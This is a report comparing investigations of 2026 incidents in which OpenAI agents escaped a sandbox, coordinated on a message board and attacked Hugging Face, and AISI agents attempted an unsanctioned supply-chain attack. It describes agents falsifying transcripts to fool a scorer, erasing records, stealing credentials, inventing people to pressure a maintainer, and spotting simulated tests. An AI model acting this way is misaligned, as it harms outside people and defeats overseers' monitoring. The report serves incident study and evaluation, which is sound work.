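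METR concluded that the agents in its final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of relevant board activity. The sample does not quite establish this, because the lower end of the confidence interval is slightly below 95%. METR also estimated that it had records of a bit over 90% of the activity, since some transcripts had gaps. If we count only the 93 messages with a known action, the interval is 86% to 97%.

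Even a larger sample could miss agents that joined the attack through a channel other than the main board. OpenAI selected most of the final transcripts because they mentioned that board, and METR tested them with messages from the same board. METR knew of several other channels, including files that agents shared through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server. This was consistent with METR's understanding, but METR did not investigate the figure carefully.

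The sampling also gave more weight to agents that posted often. An agent that read the board but never posted could be missing without affecting the result.

Even so, the test was a useful check on OpenAI, which chose and supplied all the records. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. If OpenAI had withheld many agents' transcripts, their messages would have remained on the board with no matching transcripts, unless OpenAI had removed those messages too.

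### What the larger set changed

Until the third visit, METR was not sure that each name on the board belonged to one agent. "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, usually the organiser that took over the founder's notes, but METR had thought it meant a stage of a joint project. With the fuller set of records, METR could trace almost any message to its writer, and it found that most names were used consistently.

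This also made it possible to measure the organiser's influence. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents (30%) had received work that began with an assignment from this organiser. The 95% confidence interval is wide, about 15% to 49%, but even the lower end means that its instructions reached a substantial share of the agents.

On its third visit, METR also learned that parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, were false. Agents had altered the record of their actions to try to fool the scorer. METR had not known this during its first two visits.

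METR's earlier searches missed the alterations. On the first visit, its search for deception covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. If 7% of the available transcripts contained alterations, a random sample of 10 would include none about 48% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 11% of the time. On the second visit, METR searched all 285 transcripts, but it asked about attempts to deceive humans, and these agents were trying to deceive a program. METR discovered the alterations only when it followed up the results of an earlier search, and then searched specifically for tampering.

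METR looked for subtle or long alterations but found only small, obvious tests. It argues that if agents had learned to make large changes without leaving a trace, it should also have found some partly successful attempts. This is a good reason to trust most of the transcripts, but it cannot rule out a successful alteration designed to be hard to detect. The count of 96 is a minimum, because METR's AI analysts missed several cases, including one by the founder of the main board.

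Many agents also tried to erase their past actions from the record. METR found no successful attempt by July 13, but it could not check the following week, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate the record of agents' tool use, but says that none of them affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR, however, found alterations in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and guesses that a model checking for cheating would have read transcripts like these.

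Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI considers a log unaffected when it correctly stores a false result. METR did not address the difference because it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. Which explanation is correct matters for the safeguards that OpenAI tested on records of the incident, because a monitor that reads false results may miss what an agent did.

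### What survived and what was lost

OpenAI was preserving evidence, repairing its systems and containing the models at the same time. These aims sometimes conflicted.

| Evidence | What happened to it | What investigators can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original package server | OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and preserved its storage | Perhaps what agents wrote on the earlier board, if the messages survive in the preserved storage |
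| Rebuilt package server | OpenAI brought it online on July 6 and copied the board on July 20 | Most of what agents posted, though agents had gained administrator access before the copy |
| Compromised machines | OpenAI reimaged them, replacing their contents with a clean installation | Nothing that existed only on those machines, unless OpenAI copied it first |
| Agents' files on an outside storage service | OpenAI began a process to preserve them and remove them from public view | What agents had stored there, including stolen credentials |
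| Internal research model | OpenAI had locked its weights by July 23 and stopped all use by July 25 | Nothing by questioning the model unless OpenAI restores access |
| Transcripts | Most survive with small gaps, and some end early | Most of what agents did and wrote, with estimated times |

METR writes that the move to a fresh server erased the messages on the first board, while OpenAI writes that it preserved the old server's storage. Both can be true if the messages disappeared from the running system but remain in the preserved copy. METR saw only one transcript from before the move, from the agent that OpenAI believes was the first to gain administrator access. It showed that agents were already coordinating on a board on June 26.

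The copy of the July board also lacks a full chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence and when, and of how investigators know it is unchanged. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator control of the package server on July 13 and again on July 19. With that control, they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely, because agents had little reason to make them and every attempt to change messages that METR saw had failed. However, METR had no transcripts from the agents that took control on July 19.

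Tracing messages to their authors by matching them to actions in the transcripts can show that they are probably genuine, but it cannot find deleted messages because it starts from those that still exist. METR also built a list of messages from the transcripts. This list had about 110,000 entries, compared with roughly 70,000 messages and files on the board. METR attributes the difference mainly to messages that agents tried and failed to post, and partly to duplicates. A deleted message would look much the same as a failed post in this comparison, so the list cannot show whether messages were deleted unless someone checks each entry missing from the board.

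In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 sections of the package server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. METR gives the date of the copy but not the hour, so it is unclear whether the copy was made before or after these changes.

Container resets unintentionally removed evidence. A reset could erase the recent part of a transcript and return the agent's memory to an earlier point, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. METR estimates that resets removed records of about 3 to 4% of agents' activity after the agents found the board. Two of the 100 messages in the final test came from one such gap, and the agent that sent them later wrote in its chain of thought that it did not remember doing so.

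It is also unclear from the records why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12. METR found that large parts of two batches ended together even though the batches had started at different times. This makes it less likely that the agents ran out of budget, but METR did not examine the ends of their transcripts.

A transcript can also end before its agent stops working. Three messages in the final test appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended. One came from a background program, which may have kept running after its agent had finished. Still, the fall in messages on the board suggests that most of the July 12 stops were real. To find the cause, investigators would probably need OpenAI's records of which runs its staff or software ended, and why.

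### Using AI models to read the records

Three people could not have read these records themselves. Most transcripts contained many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, one person reading full-time at an ordinary speed would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 of them.

METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. At first the model's filters against dangerous cyber requests interfered with the work, so OpenAI provided a version without them. It also raised METR's usage limit in stages from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

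For its main searches, METR had the model read every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of conduct at a time. One search looked for agents that attacked Hugging Face, and another for agents that considered alerting a human. The model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports on their findings. METR ran twelve of these searches on the full set.

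The investigators checked some of this work by hand, but the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. METR did not have time to read much of the output from at least three of the twelve searches.

The analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that thought about alerting humans returned ten results, of which METR considered only three to six genuine. A model that sorted messages by subject separated two kinds of cheating so poorly that METR combined them.

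False results like these are easier to catch than omissions, because an investigator can read the entry and see that it does not fit, while anything the model overlooks never appears on the list. METR's conclusions about what agents rarely did, such as trying to hide from humans, are therefore less certain than its conclusions about what they did often. METR could have estimated how much the model missed by having people read a random sample of sections in full, but it had little time for this in its six days on site.

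METR also noticed that Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second said the first might have made the conduct sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it. METR warns that its examples may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or make them seem more capable and better coordinated than they were.

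The choice of model also created a conflict of interest. Sol agents had taken part in the attack, and METR was asking the same model to describe what they had done. METR saw no sign that its Sol analysts had lied, but it is not confident that it would have noticed. It also worried that reading so many examples of agents helping one another might make the analysts more likely to do the same. After publication, critics asked why METR had not used another company's models as a check. This would have reduced the risk that the analysts shared the tendencies of the agents they were investigating, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential records.

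Some findings depend less on the analysts' judgement than others. METR could check its estimated times against OpenAI's exact ones, and an investigator can confirm a traced message by looking at the action that posted it. Findings about the agents' motives are harder to verify because they depend on how the analyst interpreted long passages of reasoning. METR believes that a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that without the analysts the investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

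### The dispute over access

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. OpenAI added one of these questions, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement left out three subjects that METR had earlier said such an investigation could cover: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

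OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version included more than 100 direct quotations from agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

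Critics said that the investigation was too small and too narrow. It stopped at July 13, which excluded the week when agents took control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure. Some critics also objected to the word "independent", because OpenAI could edit the report and could refuse to invite METR back after a future incident. They wanted investigators to have powers and editorial freedom closer to those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. One argued that METR should have withdrawn when it did not receive the records of how the agents began to coordinate. Others gave OpenAI some credit for inviting the investigators back twice and supplying more data each time.

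METR says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it does not want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. It says these concerns influenced how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. It still stands by its substantive conclusions, and it considers OpenAI's cooperation a strong precedent.

This admission supports part of the criticism. The prospect of future access did affect the report, and outsiders cannot tell how much because they cannot compare the drafts. They also cannot repeat the analysis, since even METR could not consult the transcripts after it left OpenAI's offices. METR says in several places that it could not confirm a detail for this reason.

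Still, the terms did not stop METR from publishing findings that were awkward for OpenAI. METR reported the altered transcripts and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, which was different from the explanation OpenAI first gave publicly. If METR had refused the terms, the public would have had less evidence on both points.

The narrow scope was a bigger problem for finding causes. METR could describe in detail how agents built a board in July, but it had almost no evidence about how their models had come to do this in May and June. OpenAI's report covers that period, but checking it was outside METR's scope. A later investigation could start with the storage that OpenAI preserved on July 5, if OpenAI has kept it and lets outsiders see it.

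## What Hugging Face and outside researchers could establish

Hugging Face began its investigation without OpenAI's records or any knowledge that OpenAI was involved. Its staff had only the traces that the agents had left on Hugging Face's systems and on an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Two months later, researchers unconnected with either company found a much larger trail on the public internet.

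### How Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, which helped it notice the break-in. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Using GLM-5.2 also meant that the investigators did not depend on a model from the family they were investigating, whereas METR later did.

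The attack came from OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI was running with the filters deliberately off. Hugging Face could not tell from the log alone which model was responsible, and wrongly suggested that it was either a jailbroken commercial model or a downloadable model without safeguards.

Hugging Face published the full timeline on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints its summary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Many of the actions came from the outside machine, a code-testing sandbox that the agents had taken over and used to launch the attack. Hugging Face retrieved some of that machine's logs while shutting the agents out, and matched them with logs from its own platform.

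The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the stages from Hugging Face and OpenAI.

| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | Actions recovered | Stage of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 9, from 02:28 | 3,779 | Agents took over the outside sandbox |
| 10 | 1,135 | Agents had not yet entered Hugging Face's production systems |
| 11 | 7,677 | Agents entered the production systems |
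| 12 | 3,892 | Agents spread through internal clusters |
| 13, until 14:14 | 1,130 | Hugging Face cut off their access |

About 28% of the actions date from July 9 and 10, before the agents entered the production systems. Hugging Face's own logs could have recorded little of this activity beyond visits to its public services, so most of the record probably came from the outside sandbox's logs. If Hugging Face had not retrieved the sandbox logs in time, its timeline might have started on July 11.

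The record still has large gaps. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the sandbox's logs and could decode most, but not all, of the programs that agents had encrypted or cut into pieces. The first action it recovered came about three and a half hours after the first message on the main board, which was on OpenAI's server, where Hugging Face could not see it. METR later counted about 700 attackers, so Hugging Face recovered an average of only 25 actions per attacker. This must be a small part of what they did, since agents could run for days. The quiet day on July 10 could therefore reflect missing logs as well as less activity.

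Hugging Face also made a web page, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion - Replay*, that plays back 17,613 logged actions from the attack at up to four times normal speed.

Hugging Face corrected its account several times as it learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the changes. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half. On July 30 Hugging Face added that an unknown third party, not the benchmark's maintainers, had deployed the outside sandbox on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal said that its own platform had not been compromised. The logs could show what agents had done on that machine more easily than who was responsible for it.

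### How two investigations became one

On July 17 the two companies were in contact about the break-in, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. They made the connection on July 20 by comparing three pieces of evidence.

The first match was between credentials. OpenAI found credentials in an outside storage account that the agents were using, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. This suggested a connection but didn't prove one, since unrelated attackers can obtain the same credentials, especially ones that users have left exposed online. OpenAI says only that the match made a connection "possible".

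Hugging Face then reported that its own evidence contained the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the storage account where OpenAI's agents kept their files. These matches are much harder to explain by chance, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to refer to an internal OpenAI server and even less to use that account.

Hugging Face's records contained a hostname that was a clue to the attacker's identity, though it is unclear when its staff first saw it or whether they could have recognised it as OpenAI's. OpenAI had an alert about its own server, but the alert did not indicate any connection to Hugging Face. Comparing the two companies' records revealed the connection because both had kept exact identifiers. A general description, such as "an agent stole cloud credentials", would have fitted many other incidents.

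### The trail of shortened links

The largest outside reconstruction began on September 11, when three engineers at Parse, a startup that turns websites into data for software developers, learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of those attempts, they found a chain of about a dozen shortened web links. Each link held a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link. Together, the fragments formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Another chain mentioned OpenAI's package server.

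The agents had left these links because they could load web pages but could not submit data to them. Instead, they stored programs piece by piece in links that other public websites would load. Parse's engineers collected links from the days of the attack and wrote software to follow the chains. They and five other researchers published the results on September 25, 2026, in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

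They found almost a million links created by the agents and reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other payloads. That is about 12 links per payload, close to the length of the first chain. *I sistemi OpenAi hanno cercato aggirare il 'non sono un robot'* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, gives about 900,000 links and 60,000 programs and messages, so the totals seem to depend on what one counts.

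The payloads filled in many details of what agents had tried to do:

- Agents tried to use an image-recognition model to pass the tests that websites use to keep out automated programs, so that they could open new Hugging Face accounts.
- They tried to send messages to other AI models, including GPT-2, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and two of Anthropic's Haiku models.
- One agent wrote a program to score exposed Hugging Face credentials and share the best five with other agents.
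- Agents tried to search Hugging Face's Slack, its internal messaging service, and download private messages.
- They also tried to delete traces of their work.

The links show what agents tried to do but generally not whether it worked, because they preserve the programs that agents wrote and rarely the results of running them. For example, Swarm traces states in a heading that agents accessed and searched Slack, while press reports described an attempt whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI had already reported in August that agents accessed Hugging Face's messaging platform, so the access is well supported. It is less clear whether agents downloaded private messages.

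Parse's team released the decoded payloads with credentials, personal data and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure removed. The public had never been able to examine so many of the agents' programs before. The team slightly exaggerated in writing that none of the details had been public, since OpenAI had already mentioned the messaging platform. Other researchers can check much of the analysis themselves, which they cannot do with the transcripts that METR read at OpenAI's offices. However, they cannot easily trace the payloads to the original links, because the team withheld the names of the shortening services.

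Anyone can create a shortened link, so the links alone are weak evidence of who wrote the programs. But after hearing from the team on September 21, Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads were duplicates of ones it already had from its own investigation. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but did not know about this list of links, which had stayed online for more than two months.

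The counts of 80,000 payloads and 17,600 actions measure different things, so the difference between them does not by itself contradict Hugging Face's description of the payloads as duplicates. Agents may have stored the same program repeatedly, or stored messages and drafts that they never ran, and one recovered program could account for several payloads. Some payloads may also have run in places that Hugging Face's logs did not cover. Matching each payload to a logged action would show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

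OpenAI's response was more limited. In a New York Times story that DT Next carried as *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, a spokesperson said the company had not had a chance to review the findings, but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating. This supports the findings in general, but OpenAI had not checked individual payloads. It expected to take months to review such activity and notify other affected organisations.

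A smaller set of files includes the output of commands, which the links mostly lack. During the attack, a threat-intelligence team automatically catalogued two public repositories where agents were leaving files for later collection. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the team recovered 510 of 544 objects, including this output and the tools that agents had used. The uploads cover less than nine hours, or about 8% of the campaign.

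The last upload was at 01:38 UTC on July 12, within minutes of when METR found that a large fraction of the agents on the main board had stopped. This could be independent evidence of the same interruption, or a coincidence, since agents might have moved to other repositories. Either way, the timing doesn't show why they stopped.

### Damage, roles and motives

Hugging Face was in the best position to assess the damage, because the agents had done most of it on its systems. According to Dubach, it found that agents had accessed an internal database, several production clusters and a few code repositories. They had also read a stored object containing 136 secret keys, while Hugging Face's controls had blocked 84 other operations on its stores of credentials and keys. It found no unauthorised changes to the software it shipped. OpenAI's records are consistent with these findings and also show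 that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Findings that something did not happen are less certain. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases, but, as Dubach points out, that finding covers only the logs the company reviewed, so some data may still have left.

Hugging Face's logs recorded when actions happened, so its times are more reliable than many of METR's. An investigator with access to both sets of records could match the actions that appear in each and use Hugging Face's times to check METR's estimates.

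The logs were much less useful for working out who did what. Even in its July 27 summary, Hugging Face wrote about "the agent", although METR later found that hundreds took part. Agents that share credentials and launch attacks from the same machine can look like a single attacker. Swarm traces refers to 700 agents, but METR had already published that figure from its study of transcripts, and anonymous links would be a poor way to count agents. Hugging Face also could not see the organiser assigning work or other agents setting deadlines, because they did this on OpenAI's server.

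This may have affected how Hugging Face interpreted some of the activity. On July 16 it said its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity". A decoy implies that an attacker meant to mislead someone. With hundreds of agents at work, some of the apparent decoys may have been failed attempts by other agents. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

Motives are even harder to establish, because the same action can serve different purposes. Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed, with names and files that suggested a link to the benchmark, and inferred that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. The inference was reasonable, but an agent trying to understand the scorer might have opened the same files. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that understanding or reaching the scorer was the more common aim.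 Hugging Face's conclusion was also not entirely independent, since OpenAI had publicly given the same explanation six days earlier.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that every destructive command the agent sent to cloud services used a setting that simulates an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that the agent was not trying to break things. The setting does mean that those commands destroyed nothing, but a simulation can also reveal whether a real command would work, so caution is only one possible explanation. The label "LOOT" on one list of stolen keys in the Parse data is also ambiguous, because it sounds like a criminal's word but is common jargon in security testing.

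Swarm traces also states that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face that the data was sensitive. Later programs can show that agents carried on after the warning, but not whether they noticed it or how they justified continuing. Researchers studying a separate group of OpenAI agents faced the same problem. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, they analysed about 18,000 posts on a public wiki and said the agents' chains of thought would probably reveal much more about their motives and strategy.

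### Reproducing the flaws but not the search for them

One part of the incident, the flaws in the Artifactory package server, was fairly easy to reproduce. OpenAI worked with JFrog, which makes Artifactory, to reproduce the flaws and check that the patches worked. Willison notes that the release notes for one updated version credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

In the basic test, engineers install the vulnerable version with the same settings, send it the input that caused the failure, and confirm that it fails again. They then install the patch and send the input again. If the failure disappears, they have good evidence that the patch stopped it, because they changed nothing else. Some flaws depend on timing or on what is in a computer's memory, so a test may need several attempts. Even so, JFrog did not need the internal research model, the benchmark or thousands of agents.

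The agents had already shown that flaws can be reproduced in this way. According to OpenAI, after one agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, agents in separate runs repeated it. They could do so because the same input triggers a flaw regardless of which model sends it or why.

Reproducing a flaw therefore shows that the agents' route was possible, but not why they looked for it or how often they would do so again. The answers depend on the model, its task, the time it has and the messages it receives from other agents. Patching the flaw doesn't directly change any of these. Two days after OpenAI blocked the June route into the package server and reported that flaw to JFrog, agents reached the internet through a different flaw, which neither company had known about.

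Testing new agents on the patched server could mislead a laboratory. If no agents broke out, they might have stopped looking for flaws, or they might have looked just as hard and found none. The laboratory would have to count escape attempts as well as successful escapes to know which had happened.

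## The UK AI Security Institute's live incidents and its later simulated tests

A laboratory can count agents' attempts without endangering anyone if it simulates the world outside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built such a test after agents in one of its own evaluations attacked real people.

### The July runs

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, practice networks in which an agent tries to reach something protected. It made 122 runs with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber requests and had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they could reach the outside world without escaping from a sandbox.

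On July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent chose an open-source project unconnected with the test and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

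Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so it is better to count runs than actions. If nine of the ten runs with these actions were Mythos 5's, its rate was 21% (9 of 43 runs), with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. Sol's rate was one run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44 runs.

These runs were not fully independent, because some agents found what others had left behind. According to AISI, one agent posted public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files with instructions for reusing them, and later agents reused them. The newsletter Risky Bulletin, in *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, says Sol was probably one of the agents that found them. If so, the contact was between models from different companies.

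METR cites AISI's report as a case of agents improvising message boards. The *Incident Report* describes something smaller than OpenAI's message board, closer to notes left for later agents. The reuse of accounts depended on several agents, but the supply-chain attack seems to have been mostly one agent's work.

AISI's explanation partly resembles OpenAI's in that a mistake in the task prompt led the agent, in some runs, to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible but can't fully explain them, because agents in the other 112 runs worked under the same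 conditions and stayed within the task.

AISI could not simply repeat the original runs. It had worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left there, and new runs on the open internet would have put more strangers at risk.

### A new test in September

On September 28, AISI published results from a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, run before OpenAI released the model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes the test, which was based on several recent incidents, including AISI's own and OpenAI's. AISI presented it as a new evaluation, not a recreation of the July events, so it is a behavioural reproduction.

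The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios, each a difficult cyber challenge with a stated target. When the agent under test issues a command, a second model, usually Claude Opus 5, writes what the command would have returned, without the command being run on a computer. The second model also plays the websites and people the agent contacts.

Most runs start from a compaction summary, a note that condenses an agent's earlier work when a long run exceeds the amount of text the model can handle. The summaries in this test described only failures, more than 19 hours of them in one example, and their suggested next steps did not mention a supply-chain attack. Starting from these summaries let AISI study agents that were already stuck without first running them for hours.

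| | July runs | September test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 |
| Task | Solve a challenge on one of two cyber ranges | Solve a challenge in one of 100 written scenarios |
| Tools | Commands ran on virtual machines | A second model made up the results |
| Number of agents | One per run, but some reused what others had left | One per run, in a separate simulated world |
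| Outside world | The open internet and real people | Websites and people played by the second model |

Astra attempted a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A run counted if the agent tried to deliver malicious code, whether or not the simulated maintainer accepted it. The researchers ran each scenario five times, which would make 500 runs each for Astra and Sol. They tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. With 500 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 25% to 33% for Astra and 4% to 9% for Sol.

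Those intervals are too narrow if runs of the same scenario tend to have the same result. At the extreme, if all five runs of each scenario always had the same result, AISI would have only 100 independent observations per model. The intervals would then be about 20% to 39% and 2% to 13%, which still do not overlap, so the difference between the two models on these scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance.

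The simulated tests let Souly and colleagues change one instruction and measure the effect, which the July runs could not do. They took the ten scenarios that had drawn the most misconduct from Astra and added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs with an attempted delivery fell from 26 of 50 (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%, with an interval of about 2% to 20%).

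The harness also affected the results. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the harness sent its standard automatic message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A harness that replied "no" might have produced a much lower rate.

OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about Astra in the system card it published with the model. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, whereas AISI found that Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be right, because AISI's scenarios give an agent a problem it has already failed to solve, and most coding work is not like that. Both rates are therefore hard to interpret without a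 description of the tasks used to measure them.

### Resuming the July attack

AISI came closer to recreating the July incident in a later investigation of Mythos 5, published in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) condensed the transcript of the real supply-chain attack into a compaction summary that stopped where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. Models then continued from that summary, while a second model again simulated the result of every command.

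The researchers wanted to find out whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional, as it had written in July. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

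So the mistaken belief, if it was one, does not explain the attack by itself. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model accepts poor arguments that let it finish its task. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. All the arguments the researchers classed as clearly invalid pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. This fits their explanation, but they had no access to the training records that could show where the tendency came from.

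Järviniemi and colleagues call these experiments replications. The experiments resemble counterfactual replay, but the researchers restored only a summary, not the agent's working environment or the real GitHub. They also removed misleading words such as "persona" from every version of the summary, so the experiments can't show how much that wording contributed to the attack in July. Because each run began with an attack already under way, the results provide little evidence of how often an agent would start one.

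The same investigation extended the September test to eight models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of runs, treating the runs as independent.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 27% to 38% |
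| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 5% to 10% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 0% to 2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | 0% to 1% |

Mythos 5 has the highest rate here, 60%, and also took most of the unsanctioned actions in July, which is some evidence that the test measures the right thing. But that rate is far above the 21% of live runs in which it took any unsanctioned action. AISI had asked for scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour and started the agents from failure, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in an ordinary cyber evaluation.

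### What simulating the outside world gains and loses

The eight-model test had about 3,300 runs, including some that the researchers used only to study reasoning, compared with 122 live runs in July. No real maintainer received any malicious code, and the researchers could give several models the same starting point. Only the starting point stays fixed, though, because the second model writes new replies each time. Two runs of the same scenario can therefore put the agent in rather different situations.

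Simulated people are a weaker substitute than simulated starting points. In July a real maintainer realised that the reviewers were invented, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. If a simulated maintainer accepts malicious code, the result reflects how the second model plays the part and doesn't show whether a person would have been fooled. Counting attempted deliveries avoids most of this problem, but a simulated maintainer's replies can still make an agent more or less likely to attempt one.

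Simulated services can also distort the rate. Runs often ended because the agent couldn't pass a simulated check that it was human or couldn't get an email address. If these obstacles were harder than the real ones, the test would understate how often an agent would get as far as an attack. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when they didn't carry out an attack, whereas the other models mostly wrote that it would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of zero may therefore be due more to lower skill than to greater restraint.

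The tests also leave out contact between agents. AISI counted five stages, from researching an outsider to delivering the code, and none of them involves other agents. A simulated GitHub also contains no accounts left over from an earlier run. OpenAI's evaluation after the Hugging Face attack has a similar gap.

AISI worried most about agents recognising the simulation, and it looked for signs of this in their chains of thought. In the eight-model test, Astra stated that its tool results were fake in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol and under 10% for each of the others. AISI had already tried to make the September test more realistic by giving the second model tools for calculations it tended to get wrong and letting it go back and correct mistakes that the agent noticed. Even so, the researchers left Astra out of their main conclusions about the resumed July attack.

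An agent that knows nobody can be hurt may attack more freely, in which case Astra's 29.2% is too high. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have happened but offer three replies. First, Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Second, some of the errors it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist (it once counted 63 characters in a string of 64), so it may have been looking for an excuse. Third, the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the target was real. The third reply is correct but concerns obedience, so it doesn't settle whether Astra would have attacked a person it firmly believed was real.

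An agent can also have a lower rate if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 because training improved or because the newer model was better at spotting a test.

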